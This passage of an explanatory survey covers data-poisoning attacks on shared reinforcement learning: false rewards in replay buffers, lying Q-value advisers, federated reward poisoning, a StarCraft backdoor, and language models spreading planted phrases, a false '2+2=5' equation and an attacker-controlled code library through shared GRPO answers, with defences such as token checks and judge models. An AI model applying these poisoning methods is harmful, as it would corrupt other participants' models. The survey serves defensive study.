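The mixed attack avoids this limit. Whenever an agent chooses the wrong action, the attacker sends the target action to the environment instead and gives the agent a reward of 0, so choosing the wrong action never leads to a better state and never benefits the agent. If the target's rewards are always positive, the total cost grows more slowly than the number of steps against any no-regret learner, and the attacker needs no prior knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm. In a simulation of the two-step game over 10 million episodes, the cost of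 attacks on rewards alone or actions alone kept growing in proportion to time, while the growth in the mixed attack's cost slowed. All three attacks worked when the target was to defect only in the good state.

Someone who edits a buffer can't change actions that agents have already taken, but could achieve a similar effect by changing the stored next state as well as the reward. A record of a wrong action would then show a reward of 0 and a next state that the target action would have produced. Liu and Lai don't study this version.

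More recent work on steering learning agents uses real payments instead of false rewards. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), the payer doesn't know the agents' utility functions at first and learns them from the agents' responses. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) proves that the average payment can shrink to zero while the outcome approaches the best the payer could achieve. These results suggest that a patient attacker wouldn't need to know the game in advance either.

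### How much carries over to a live shared buffer

The attacks on fixed datasets describe someone with write access to the whole buffer much better than they describe a dishonest agent. Suppose ten pairs of robots share their data and record every combination of actions equally often, and one pair writes only false rewards of 5 for idling and −5 for carrying. The attack fails because carrying still has the higher average reward whatever the other robot does: 3.1 against 1.4 for idling when the other carries, and 1.3 against 0.5 when the other idles.

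It could succeed if the honest robots had already learned to carry, because they would rarely record idling. The dishonest pair could then supply most of the idling records and push the average reward for idling towards 5, above the true reward of 4 for joint carrying. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies a related kind of shared data, in which records show which of two runs each agent prefers. It bounds the damage when an attacker can alter only a limited fraction of the records.

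The dominance attack also assumes that learners keep track of each other's actions, but many agents that share a buffer treat the others as part of the environment. In the first game above, such a learner would calculate average rewards of 1.2 for action 1 and 1.8 for action 2, and would choose action 2 even though action 1 is dominant. The single-agent calculation applies to attacks on these learners.

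The effects of editing rewards are also less certain with neural networks, because changing one reward shifts the values of similar states. The experiments on faking an equilibrium used only rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, and Liu and Lai's experiments used games with three and eight states. Neither set of experiments tested deep networks trained from a live replay buffer.

A live buffer also keeps receiving true rewards, so the attacker has to keep editing, though the edits can be small on average. Suppose both warehouse robots now idle, except that each acts at random in 10% of steps and so carries in 5%. If the attacker edits every record of carrying before the robots learn from it, the edits average about 0.22 per step, compared with 2.6 per record in the original dataset. The average is low because most new records show both robots idling, and the true reward for that already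 suits the attacker. In Liu and Lai's game, the attacker lacks this advantage because the records that need editing are the ones the agents produce by following the target.

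## What have experiments with dishonest or faulty agents found?

No published experiment appears to have placed a false reward in a buffer shared by several agents and tracked its effect on each of them, so the earlier estimates of how many agents one record would mislead have not been tested directly. According to *Poisoning the Well* (2023), many researchers have studied attacks on single learners, but attacks on groups of learning agents "remain largely overlooked". Wu and colleagues' attack on a fixed dataset is the closest in design, because every agent learns from the edited rewards, but that work is theoretical.

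In the closest experiments, either agents shared something other than stored transitions or attackers corrupted something other than the reward. Similarly, *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that false content planted in the shared memory of language-model agents later misled teammates.

### Advisers that lie about Q-values

In *BRNES*, Hossain, La and colleagues (2023) studied agents that learn to reach a goal on a grid. Each agent has its own table of Q-values and can request Q-values from nearby agents. An agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1.5 for hitting an obstacle. The obstacles move at random, and an episode ends when every agent has reached the goal.

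A dishonest adviser shuffles its Q-values for the four possible moves and adds noise about as large as the maximum reward. Hossain and colleagues point out that an adviser that always sent very large values would be easy to detect, and small values would do little harm.

Their defence, BRNES, has two parts. An agent takes advice only from a zone around its current position, and all agents start each episode in random places, so the same liar is unlikely to stay near the same victim. The agent also averages its neighbours' Q-values for each action and gives that average much less weight than its own estimate:

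new Q = 0.85 × own Q + 0.15 × neighbours' average

The agent then acts and makes an ordinary Q-learning update from the reward it receives. In the experiments, agents asked for advice only in states they had already visited at least 100 times, so they usually had some evidence of their own to weigh against dishonest advice.

Hossain and colleagues compared BRNES with two earlier advice-sharing methods, AdhocTD and DA-RL. They measured steps to the goal, total reward and the average learning time before the agents reached the goal. The table gives the times in seconds.

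| Grid | Dishonest agents | AdhocTD | DA-RL | BRNES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5, 5 agents | 0% | 91 | 700 | 552 |
| 5 × 5, 5 agents | 40% | 4,170 | 970 | 754 |
| 10 × 10, 10 agents | 0% | 750 | 1,033 | 1,189 |
| 10 × 10, 10 agents | 40% | 15,640 | 2,660 | 1,878 |
| 30 × 30, 20 agents | 0% | 45,488 | 71,479 | 61,694 |
| 30 × 30, 20 agents | 40% | 245,426 | 146,296 | 103,787 |

The paper's headline speed-ups for BRNES, 8.32 times over AdhocTD and 1.41 times over DA-RL, come from the 10 × 10 grid with 40% dishonest agents. On the largest grid, the speed-up over AdhocTD was only about 2.4 times. With no dishonest agents, AdhocTD was the fastest method on all three grids. BRNES requires extra work, and its honest advisers add noise to their answers for privacy.

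The figure of 8.32 mostly reflects how much dishonest agents slow AdhocTD. On the 10 × 10 grid, they made AdhocTD about 21 times slower, DA-RL 2.6 times slower and BRNES 1.6 times slower. On the smallest grid, they slowed both DA-RL and BRNES by a factor of about 1.4, and BRNES was already faster than DA-RL there when all agents were honest.

Hossain and colleagues varied the number of liars, the size of the grid and the amount of privacy noise, but did not test the zone and the weighting separately. A calculation suggests that the weighting alone would not protect an agent. If an agent correctly values action B at 0 and its only adviser reports 10, the advice raises the agent's estimate to 1.5, above the true value of 1 for action A in the earlier two-action task. If the adviser lied before every step, and the agent took B each time and received 0, its estimate would settle at about 6. Protection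 against a persistent liar would have to come from honest neighbours or from the liar moving out of range.

### Why advice is not a shared transition

The weighting formula has the same form as a Q-learning update with a learning rate of 0.15, so one false Q-value of 10 does slightly more damage than one replay of a false reward of 10 at a learning rate of 0.1. Sharing Q-values and sharing experiences differ in what happens before and after that update.

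A Q-value includes an estimate of all future rewards, so a dishonest agent that sends a false one can misrepresent a distant outcome in a single message. A false reward changes the values of earlier states only after the learner has replayed the steps that lead to it.

An agent in BRNES uses each piece of advice once, whereas a typical DQN replays a false transition about eight times. Moving away from a dishonest adviser stops the bad advice, but wouldn't stop a learner from replaying records the adviser had already sent.

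An agent in BRNES can also receive estimates for the same state from several neighbours at once, so honest estimates immediately dilute a false one. A replay buffer does not guarantee this dilution, especially under selective relay.

### Faulty workers that pool fresh experience

Zhao, Peña Queralta and colleagues came closer to transition sharing in *Ubiquitous Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge* (2020), but they did not use a replay buffer. Sixteen workers played separate copies of the Atari games Pong and Breakout and sent their experience to a learner that trained one policy for all of them. The learner used A2C, an actor-critic method that discards experience after each update. Each update used 80 steps, five from each worker, and training lasted 10 million steps.

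A faulty worker sometimes carried out the opposite of the action the policy had chosen. Zhao and colleagues say that the workers did this "unknowingly", which suggests that the workers recorded the intended action. If so, the pooled data paired the intended action with the reward and next state from a different action, much as the off-by-one error described earlier would. The reward would be false for the recorded action even though the game had calculated it correctly.

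Pong tolerated more errors than Breakout:

| Wrong actions, as labelled in the study | Pong | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | not reported | acceptable |
| 5% | close to normal | not reported as acceptable |
| 10% | learned, with slight instability | failed |
| 20% | failed | not reported |

In Pong, training also failed when one of the 16 workers was wrong all the time.

The percentages are shares of the faulty worker's own actions, not of the data pooled from all 16 workers. In one setting labelled 5%, a single worker acted wrongly in half of its steps during one update in ten, which made up only about 0.3% of the pooled data. The 20% setting that stopped learning in Pong made up about 1.25% of the pooled data, and the 10% setting that stopped learning in Breakout made up about 0.6%. The worker that was always wrong supplied 6.25% of the pooled data.

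It is surprising that so few errors in the data could prevent learning. Even if each wrong action pushed the policy in exactly the wrong direction, errors in 0.6% of the data would reduce the useful signal by only about 1.2%. Deep reinforcement learning can succeed or fail by chance, and Zhao and colleagues describe no repeated runs, so the thresholds need replication. The paper's conclusion also describes robot arms reaching for an object, but its experiments don't include any.

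Zhao and colleagues conclude that the total fraction of wrong actions matters more than how the errors are spread among workers. This fits the earlier calculations for a single shared buffer, where the outcome depends on the proportion of false records and not on which agents wrote them.

### One touch that pays every agent

*Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Choi, Cho and Lee, 2025) describes an attack that gives a false reward to a whole team at once. The agents are simulated four-legged robots, called crawlers, that learn to walk towards a target. A crawler earns up to 1 per step for walking at the right speed while facing the target, and another 1 for touching it. The attacker adds a cube to the arena. When any crawler touches the cube, the program gives a reward of 100 to as many as ten crawlers and moves the cube elsewhere.

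One touch therefore gives each crawler as much reward as 100 steps of perfect walking. But only the crawler that touched the cube has a transition that connects the reward with the touch. The other nine receive 100 for whatever they were doing at the time. If each crawler learned separately, these rewards would add a lot of noise without teaching the other nine to seek the cube. They could all learn from the crawler that touched it if they trained one policy on pooled experience.

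The design by Choi and colleagues includes both PPO, which learns from fresh experience, and SAC, which uses a replay buffer. Training the crawlers with SAC from a shared buffer would come close to the missing experiment, although the attack would supply false rewards repeatedly rather than once. Choi and colleagues say that the crawlers abandon normal walking and rush to the cube, but the figures in their results table are marked as pending, and the graph of rewards during training is a placeholder.

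A second account of the work describes a taxi-dispatch task in which the attacker alters a fraction of the rewards during training. Choi and colleagues report that the policy visibly collapses when this fraction exceeds a threshold, while smaller fractions worsen it by no more than ordinary training noise could explain. They say that larger teams are easier to attack because a shared value function spreads each altered reward across more updates. The claim is hard to assess because they don't give the threshold or say how much it changes with team size.

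Other work also provides little evidence for a general threshold. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an attack that flips the sign of a team's rewards, and cites earlier work as showing that flipping about 5% of experiences can destroy training. Han and colleagues allowed their attacker the same 5%, but their single learner still found the optimal actions, although it took longer.

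### False rewards that reach others as parameters

In *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Etesami and Rathi (2024) falsified one learner's rewards and measured the effect on the whole group. The learners shared network parameters, not transitions. Each trained on its own data for five local steps, then sent its parameters to a server, which averaged them and sent the result back as everyone's starting point for the next round.

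In the version for actor-critic learners, the attacker trains two critics. The private critic learns from the true rewards and helps the attacker to work out which changes would do the most harm. The public critic learns from the false rewards, and the attacker sends it to the server with the corrupted policy. The false rewards follow this rule:

false rewards = true rewards − ε ∇J / ‖∇J‖

J measures how well the policy performs under the true rewards, and ∇J points in the direction in which changing the rewards would increase J fastest. The attacker moves the rewards in the opposite direction. Dividing by the length of ∇J makes the size of the change equal to the attack budget, ε.

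One attacker with a budget of 1 could spoil groups of up to three or four learners, depending on the task. In a pole-balancing task with a simple policy-gradient method, the attack worked on a group of four and failed on a group of five. One attacker with a budget of 100 could spoil a group of 100. Ma and colleagues averaged their results over five random seeds.

If the attacker spread the change evenly over a 300-step episode, a budget of 1 would alter each reward by about 0.06, and a budget of 100 would alter each by about 5.8. Each step in pole balancing normally earns a reward of 1, so the larger budget could turn every reward into a heavy penalty. The result for 100 learners shows that averaging parameters does not protect a group against very large false rewards.

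Ma and colleagues also prove that the attack can reduce the group's performance in a single round, under assumptions that include one local training step per round. The limit on the guaranteed loss is inversely proportional to the square of the number of learners, other things being equal, so doubling the group would cut it to a quarter. But an earlier version of the work, *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023), reports that the attack kept working as the group grew from 4 to 100 learners, provided the proportion of attackers stayed fixed.

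A larger group is thus harder for one federated attacker to disrupt, whereas Choi and colleagues say that larger teams are easier to attack. These findings need not conflict, because a federated server averages the corrupted parameters with everyone else's, so one learner's influence shrinks as the group grows. The cube rewards every crawler, so each touch produces more false rewards in a larger team. Single shared buffers and relay differ in a similar way, as the earlier replay counts show.

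Ma and colleagues tested a defence in which the server runs each submitted policy and weights it by its average score. If three honest policies each score 200 and the corrupted one scores 50, the corrupted policy receives a weight of 50/650, or about 8%, instead of the 25% it would have with equal weighting. The defence reduced the damage in pole balancing and two simulated walking tasks, but failed on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

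Ma and colleagues attribute the failure to the complexity of the task. The formula may also be at fault, because scores in HalfCheetah can be negative. If three honest policies scored −200 and the corrupted one scored −400, the corrupted policy would receive a weight of 40%, the largest of the four. Better averaging rules might not solve the problem. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) reports an attack that defeats existing robust methods by changing the direction of the combined update as much as possible, instead of its size.

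### Harm through behaviour

An attacker can also damage shared learning without falsifying any rewards. In *Model and Method*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) interfere with how agents in a cooperative team choose their actions during training. They limit the interference so that the other agents cannot distinguish it from ordinary random exploration. The replay data is accurate, but the attacker has influenced which experiences it contains.

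*Model and Method* reports that this significantly undermines cooperative learning by upsetting the balance between exploring and using what the agents already know. In the two-action task, an attacker who steers exploratory steps towards B could keep agents from correcting an underestimate of A's value, even though every record in the buffer would be accurate.

False rewards can also affect teammates that never learn from them. In *BLAST* (2025), the attacker falsifies rewards in one agent's own replay buffer to train a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. In tests on battles from the video game StarCraft, the triggered agent left the main fight and moved within sight of its teammates, drawing some of them into bad positions. The others stopped concentrating their fire, and the whole team died.

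During the backdoor training, the team's results in battles without the trigger first fell, then recovered to about their previous level. Someone who tested the trained team only without the trigger could therefore miss the attack. The teammates' buffers contained no false rewards, so a defense that removes false rewards from them would not help.

*Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (2025) shows theoretically that, in a class of games with a single Nash equilibrium, an attacker can make all the players settle away from that equilibrium by falsifying the payoffs that one player observes. The total falsification needed grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The other players see their true payoffs, but they adapt to a player that has learned from false ones.

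### How the experiments compare

| Study | What the fault or attack changed | What the agents shared | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Q-values sent as advice | Q-values | Steps, reward and time to goal |
| Zhao and colleagues | Actions carried out by workers | Fresh experience and one policy | Whether the policy learned the game |
| Choi and colleagues, crawlers | Rewards paid to the whole team | The reward signal | Walking reward and cube contacts, with no figures |
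| Ma and colleagues | One learner's rewards | Network parameters | Average reward of the server's policy |
| *Model and Method* | Choice of actions during training | A cooperative task | Team performance |
| *BLAST* | One agent's stored rewards | A cooperative task | Team rewards and wins |

The clearest evidence that false rewards given to one learner can harm others comes from Ma and colleagues and from *BLAST*, but the other learners in those studies did not replay the false records. Zhao and colleagues pooled experience directly, but their learner used each step only once. The evidence is therefore stronger for harm spreading indirectly, through parameters and behaviour, than for harm spreading directly through a shared replay buffer.

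The main measures also describe groups or shared policies, not how a particular record affects each agent. In the two-action task, average reward would fall by the same amount whether two out of ten agents always chose B or all ten chose it a fifth of the time. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to log each agent's Q-values and choices, and when it replayed the false reward.

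## What happens when language models train on each other's answers?

Language models can also learn from each other's experience by exchanging answers. Researchers have tested the effect of dishonest participants in such a group, and the results are clearer than those for shared replay buffers. With one dishonest participant for every three honest ones, the honest participants' models learned to put an irrelevant phrase into nearly all their answers. The phrase spread inside correct answers, so the attack didn't require falsified rewards.

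### How GRPO scores a group of answers

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To improve a model's mathematics or programming, developers often use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method from 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and a program gives each answer a reward, typically 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each answer:

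A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Here r_i is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the model writes 12 answers and 6 are correct. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so every token of a correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and every token of a wrong one gets −1. If only one answer is correct, its tokens get +3.3 and the tokens of the other 11 get −0.3. If all 12 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

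A lone correct answer gets so much weight partly because of the division by σ. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls this a difficulty bias because very easy and very hard prompts produce larger advantages than prompts the model gets right half the time. Under Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, the lone correct answer would get an advantage of 0.92, compared with 0.5 for each correct answer in the evenly split group.

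Exchanging answers takes little bandwidth because they are just text. A batch of 384 answers of up to 1,024 tokens each takes up at most about 1.6 megabytes at four bytes per token. A 1.5-billion-parameter model takes up about 3 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Models with different designs can also exchange text, but generally not parameters.

Developers normally apply GRPO to answers the model has just written, but the advantage formula doesn't depend on which model wrote them. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2026) argues that such methods are off-policy, meaning they can learn from another policy's outputs.

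### SAPO, a system built on exchanged answers

Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing is Caring*, describe a system called Swarm Sampling Policy Optimization (SAPO). Each participant, or node, trains its own model and repeats these steps:

1. The node picks questions from its own collection and writes a group of answers to each.
2. It sends some of these questions to the other nodes, together with the correct solutions and its groups of answers.
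3. It assembles a training set from its own groups and some that the others have sent.
4. It calculates all the rewards itself and updates its model, using GRPO or a similar method.

In the last step, the node treats the received text as if its own model had written it, no matter how unlikely that is. SAPO lacks the importance weight used by Christianos and colleagues, which would have reduced the influence of text that the receiving model would hardly ever produce.

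Amico and colleagues tested SAPO on eight copies of Qwen2.5, a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The models trained for 2,000 rounds on nine kinds of puzzle, including arithmetic, logic and calendar problems. Each model used eight groups of eight answers per round, and the experiments varied only how many of those groups came from other models.

| Own groups | Others' groups | Total reward | Gain over no sharing |
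|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 561.79 | – |
| 6 | 2 | 854.43 | 52.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093.31 | 94.6% |
| 2 | 6 | 945.87 | 68.4% |

Some of this gain may come from filtering rather than from learning what other models discovered. Before choosing from the shared pool, the models discarded groups in which every advantage was 0. A model without sharing had to use all eight of its own groups, including any that provided no training signal.

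The models that took six of their eight groups from others swung widely between improving and forgetting what they had learned. Amico and colleagues suggest that good models were learning from the answers of worse ones, and that the shared pool got worse when the models took a lot from it and contributed little. All the models were honest, so instability in a group like this isn't by itself a sign of an attack.

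In early tests, Amico and colleagues gave the models an extra reward for formatting their answers correctly. They soon dropped this reward because the correct format spread through the group almost immediately without it. Correctly formatted answers were more likely to earn the ordinary reward, and the models that received these answers picked up the format along with the solution.

Thousands of volunteers later ran SAPO on their own computers. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models did better in the group than alone after about 175 rounds, but the stronger 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 did about equally well either way. Gensyn's *RL Swarm* describes the platform the volunteers used as "fully open and permissionless", so anyone could send answers to the others. Amico and colleagues acknowledge that large groups can't assume trust and suggest that nodes filter what they receive.

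### Unwanted content with a true reward

Unlike a learner with a shared replay buffer, a SAPO node doesn't rely on the sender's reward. A sender therefore gains nothing by claiming that its answer earned a reward of 10, though it still controls the full text of the answer.

Suppose an answer begins "All hail to the thief", then works through a problem about the price of laptops and reaches the correct total. The receiver's scoring program finds the right total and awards 1. The reward is correct, and running the program again would give the same result. The sender has injected only the phrase, but the reward makes the receiver learn it. As with the boat that circled the lagoon, the problem is an omission in the reward function, which checks the total and ignores the phrase.

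GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it cannot credit the arithmetic without also crediting the irrelevant phrase. The phrase may even change the model more than the arithmetic does, because the model gave most of its tokens a low probability. The update to a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so a token with a probability of 0.01 gets an update about 20 times as large as one with a probability of 0.95.

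Later rewards don't correct this mistake the way they corrected the false bonus in the two-action task, because a model that has picked up the phrase and still solves the problem receives 1, as it would have without the phrase. The model also starts sending the phrase to others in its own answers, so every model that learns it becomes a new source, whereas agents in SUPER don't pass on the false records they receive.

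### Four attacks on models that share answers

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested this kind of attack on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters. One node in four was dishonest, except in experiments that varied the proportion. In each iteration, the four nodes together produced 12 answers to each of 32 prompts, and every honest node then trained on all 384 answers. They ran each experiment for 100 iterations and repeated it with five random seeds.

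The nodes can divide this work in two ways. In the vertical setting, each node chooses its own 8 prompts and writes all 12 answers to each. In the horizontal setting, all the nodes answer the same 32 prompts, and each node writes 3 of the 12 answers to each prompt. A dishonest node writes 96 answers either way, but it controls whole groups only in the vertical setting.

| Unwanted behaviour | Setting | Effect on the honest models |
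|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase in the working | Horizontal | In almost 100% of answers within about 40 iterations |
| A false equation: 2 and 2 make 5 | Vertical | Success rate of about 90% |
| Use of an outside code library that an attacker might control | Horizontal | Success rate of over 50% |
| Needlessly long answers | Vertical | More than double the length |

The scoring program checked only the final result, so the dishonest node's answers could contain the false equation and still earn a full reward by ending with the right number. The honest models sometimes let the equation change their final result, as in one answer where 2 + 2 = 5 rides at a fairground led to the wrong number of tickets. Their accuracy fell on test questions that involved adding or multiplying 2 and 2. The 90% success rate slightly understates the damage because the honest models sometimes made 2 and 2 equal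 3, which Blagoev and colleagues counted as a failed attack.

The code attack was less successful partly because many of the problems didn't need any functions from the attacker's library. But it could be the most dangerous in practice, because the library might do nothing harmful during training and its owner could change it after people had started using the model.

When Blagoev and colleagues withheld the solutions from the nodes, the dishonest node could usually work them out itself, and the two attacks tested this way worked about as well as before.

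The researchers also tried the attacks on Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters. Most attacks took longer to succeed, which they attribute to the larger models' better answers, but the attack on answer length became more effective. These models are still small, so it is uncertain how well the attacks would work on the largest ones.

### How many dishonest nodes it takes

The number of dishonest nodes matters less than the share of answers they write. Two dishonest nodes in a group of eight write 25% of the answers, the same share as one in a group of four.

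The effect of that share depends on how the nodes divide the work. In the horizontal setting, an attack weakens as the honest models improve. Suppose 3 of the 12 answers in a group are poisoned, meaning they contain the unwanted content, and all 3 are correct. If the 9 honest answers are wrong, each poisoned answer gets an advantage of 1.7. If 6 of the 9 are correct, that advantage falls to 0.6. If all 9 are correct, the advantage is 0 and the models learn nothing from the group, including the unwanted content.

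A dishonest node in the vertical setting doesn't face this competition, because it generates every answer in its groups. Blagoev and colleagues calculate that poisoned answers have the most influence when they make up about half of a group. If a fraction c of the answers are both poisoned and correct, and the rest get no reward, the poisoned answers have a combined influence of √(c(1 − c)). This is 0.5 when c is one half and still 0.4 when c is one fifth.

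The experiments followed the same pattern. The phrase attack failed in the horizontal setting when the dishonest share was very low, but in the vertical setting, the false equation still spread almost as well when Blagoev and colleagues reduced the share.

SAPO resembles the vertical setting, and it discards groups with zero advantage, which could help an attacker. If one node in eight is dishonest, it writes one in seven of the groups that another node can choose from. Suppose half of the honest groups have zero advantage, while the dishonest node makes sure that all of its own have nonzero advantage. Discarding the zero-advantage groups then raises the dishonest share from one in seven to one in four.

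### Checking whether the model could have written the answer

Defences from federated learning are hard to apply here. Gensyn's *Hail to the Thief*, an article about the study, explains that those methods look for unusual numbers in the updates participants send, but here the participants send text. Blagoev and colleagues also reject discarding answers with unusual rewards. Early in training, a model may depend on the rare correct answer, just as a replay learner may depend on a rare transition with a large TD error.

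They first tried penalising each model for drifting from its original behaviour, a common addition to GRPO. The penalty gave little protection at either strength they tested, and it slowed learning when every node was honest.

The first proposed defence works only if all the nodes run the same model. In the experiments, the models chose each token from the 50 most likely. A node can therefore check an answer it receives by running it through its own model and rejecting it if any token falls outside the top 50. This takes a single pass through a model the node already has, and it should reject almost no answers from honest nodes as long as all the nodes keep their models and settings identical.

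The check stopped the irrelevant phrase and the code library, but Gensyn reports that it caught only about 20% of the false equations. Most got through because a small model ranks "5" among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". The check had no effect on the attack that lengthened answers, since the dishonest node took its long answers from the model itself. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a stricter version in which nodes can reproduce each other's answers exactly. The INTELLECT-2 training run has used proofs that a rollout came from the stated model.

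If the nodes run different models, the check is of little use, because an answer that is improbable under one model may be normal for another. A node would need a copy of every other participant's model to tell whether an answer was normal for the model that produced it.

### Asking another model to judge the answers

The second defence adds a judge, a separate language model that checks whether each answer is correct and free of irrelevant or malicious content. Any answer the judge rejects gets a reward of 0. Blagoev and colleagues used a version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, more than nine times as many as each model in training. They instructed it to check every step and write down its criticisms before giving a verdict.

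With the judge in place, the phrase and the code library didn't spread at all. The false equation spread until about iteration 50, and then the honest models unlearned it. The judge also reads the honest models' own answers, so it provides a correction that the ordinary reward doesn't.

GRPO strongly reinforces rare successes, which may help explain why the false equation spread at first. In a separate test, the judge accepted 1.54% of answers with false equations. At that rate, a dishonest node that writes 96 such answers per iteration would have one or two accepted. An accepted answer receives an advantage of 3.3 if it is the only one in its group to earn a reward.

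The same test compared judges of different sizes:

| Judge | Accepted answers with a false equation | Accepted answers with the phrase | Accepted honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 14 billion | 1.54% | 3.75% | 74.75% |
| 14 billion, verdict only | 19.44% | 86% | 95% |
| 32 billion | 1.23% | 37% | 96% |

The 14-billion-parameter judge caught nearly all the poisoned answers but also rejected a quarter of the honest ones, which were good solutions from the dataset. In a group with eight correct answers out of 12, it would reject about two. Those two would get an advantage of −1, the same as the wrong answers, and the model would learn to avoid them. The largest judge accepted almost all the honest answers, but it often failed to mention the irrelevant phrase in its criticisms. Blagoev and colleagues think larger models may concentrate on the mathematics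 and overlook unrelated material.

The judge also requires a lot of compute because it has to read every answer and write a critique of it in every iteration. To avoid this extra computation, Blagoev and colleagues had the models in training judge the answers instead, but those models ended up accepting everything. Training rewarded them for correct answers but not for accurate verdicts, so it gave them no incentive to reject a poisoned answer with a high reward.

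Neither defence stopped the attack that lengthened answers. The long answers were correct and relevant, and the model could have written them by chance. Some versions of GRPO may also encourage length without any attack, so an increase in length doesn't prove that someone is interfering. According to *What Broke & Why*, averaging the loss over an answer's tokens reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. A limit on length would contain the damage, but it has to suit the task, because some problems need long answers.

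Blagoev and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about the defences, so their results for the judge show only how well it catches attackers who aren't trying to evade it. They warn that an attacker might add text designed to make the judge approve an answer.

### False solutions and training on one example

SAPO can still produce a false reward. Each node sends the correct solution along with the question, and the receiver's scoring program may rely on it. If the sender supplies a false solution, the receiver will calculate a false reward even though its own program is sound. If only one answer in a group of 12 matches the false solution, it gets an advantage of +3.3, while a correct answer gets −0.3. Neither Amico and colleagues nor Blagoev and colleagues tested false solutions. A node could protect itself by solving the problem with its own program, but only for tasks where such a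 program exists.

In *It Takes One to Bias Them All* (2026), Deng, Zhu and colleagues used GRPO to train language models on one biased example. According to PulseAugur, a site that summarises AI research, the results suggest that such training can readily override the safeguards developers build into a model.

One example can have a large effect in GRPO because the language model generates a new group of answers each time it returns to the prompt, whereas a Q-learner that replays a false transition trains on the same record every time. If the scoring favours biased answers, the model can train on many different ones, which may help it learn a general habit instead of one particular sentence. In a shared pool, a single bad question would be mixed with many good ones, so its effect would probably be smaller than in a model that trains on nothing else.

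### Newer ways of sharing answers

Later research on sharing has mainly tried to make it work between honest models of different kinds. In *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, which started with an average score of 0.635 on seven mathematics benchmarks. GRPO alone raised this to 0.717. When the model simply pooled its answers with those of a stronger version of itself, it scored 0.583, below its starting score. With the paper's method, HACPO, it reached 0.755.

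HACPO adjusts how much a model learns from each partner's answers, in part by giving more weight to partners with higher average rewards. This makes sense among honest models, but a dishonest node whose poisoned answers are always correct would look like the best partner. If its average reward were 1 and the receiver's were 0.5, its answers would count double.

A second adjustment reduces the weight of answers that the receiver would be unlikely to write. It averages over the whole answer, so a short insertion makes little difference. Suppose a 200-token answer includes a five-token phrase, and the receiver gives each of those five tokens a probability 1,000 times lower than the sender does. If both models give every other token the same probability, the weight falls only to 1,000^(−5/200), or 0.84. HACPO can square this figure or raise it to a higher power, but squaring still leaves 0.71.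 Combined with the double weight for a strong partner, the poisoned answer would still outweigh a correct answer written by the receiver. These figures are calculations, and Zhang and colleagues designed HACPO to handle differences between models, not dishonesty.

In *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026) compared three levels of sharing between two Qwen models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. Pooling whole answers lowered the models' average accuracy compared with training each model separately. Sharing only rewards was stable and gave a modest improvement for most of training. The best results came from sharing a single correct answer only when the receiving model had failed to find one itself.

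Sharing only rewards would keep unwanted text out, but false rewards would again be a problem. Suppose a model gets 6 of its 12 answers right and a dishonest partner reports 12 successes out of 12. If the model calculated its advantages from the pooled rewards alone, its correct answers would get +0.6 instead of +1, and its wrong ones −1.7 instead of −1. This would distort the size of the updates, but correct answers would still get higher advantages than wrong ones. As long as the model accepts only rewards between 0 and 1, its partner can't push a correct answer below the average. If it accepted a reward of 100, all its own answers could get negative advantages. The actual method mixes the pooled result with the model's own and limits its size, which would reduce the distortion further.

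The most successful method in the comparison could also let in unwanted content most easily. Liu and colleagues choose at random among the partners' correct answers and train the receiver to imitate the chosen one directly. A poisoned answer with the right result could be chosen, and this would happen when the receiver has no correct answer of its own to learn from. Adding honest partners that can also solve the problem would make the poisoned answer less likely to be picked.

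Language-model training may also start to use replay more. Developers have mostly trained on fresh answers, but *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* reports that a well-designed replay buffer can greatly reduce the computation needed to generate answers. If the models that share answers also stored them for reuse, each model could train on the same poisoned answer several times.

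## Can a stored record be proved genuine?

A system can prove that nobody has altered a record since a particular agent wrote it. Proving that the record is accurate requires recomputing the reward from a trusted source or running the step again.

In the corridor example, the second robot turned left from A, entered the cupboard and earned 0, but the false record lists a reward of 1. The table shows which checks would catch the false 1, depending on where it was introduced.

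| Check | Sensor or scoring program | Dishonest writer | Channel | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range and format | No | No | No | No |
| Hash, kept out of the attacker's reach | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Writer's signature | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hash chain | No | No | Yes | Yes, and it reveals deletions |
| Recomputing the reward | If the recorded states are true | If the recorded states are true | If the recorded states are true | If the recorded states are true |
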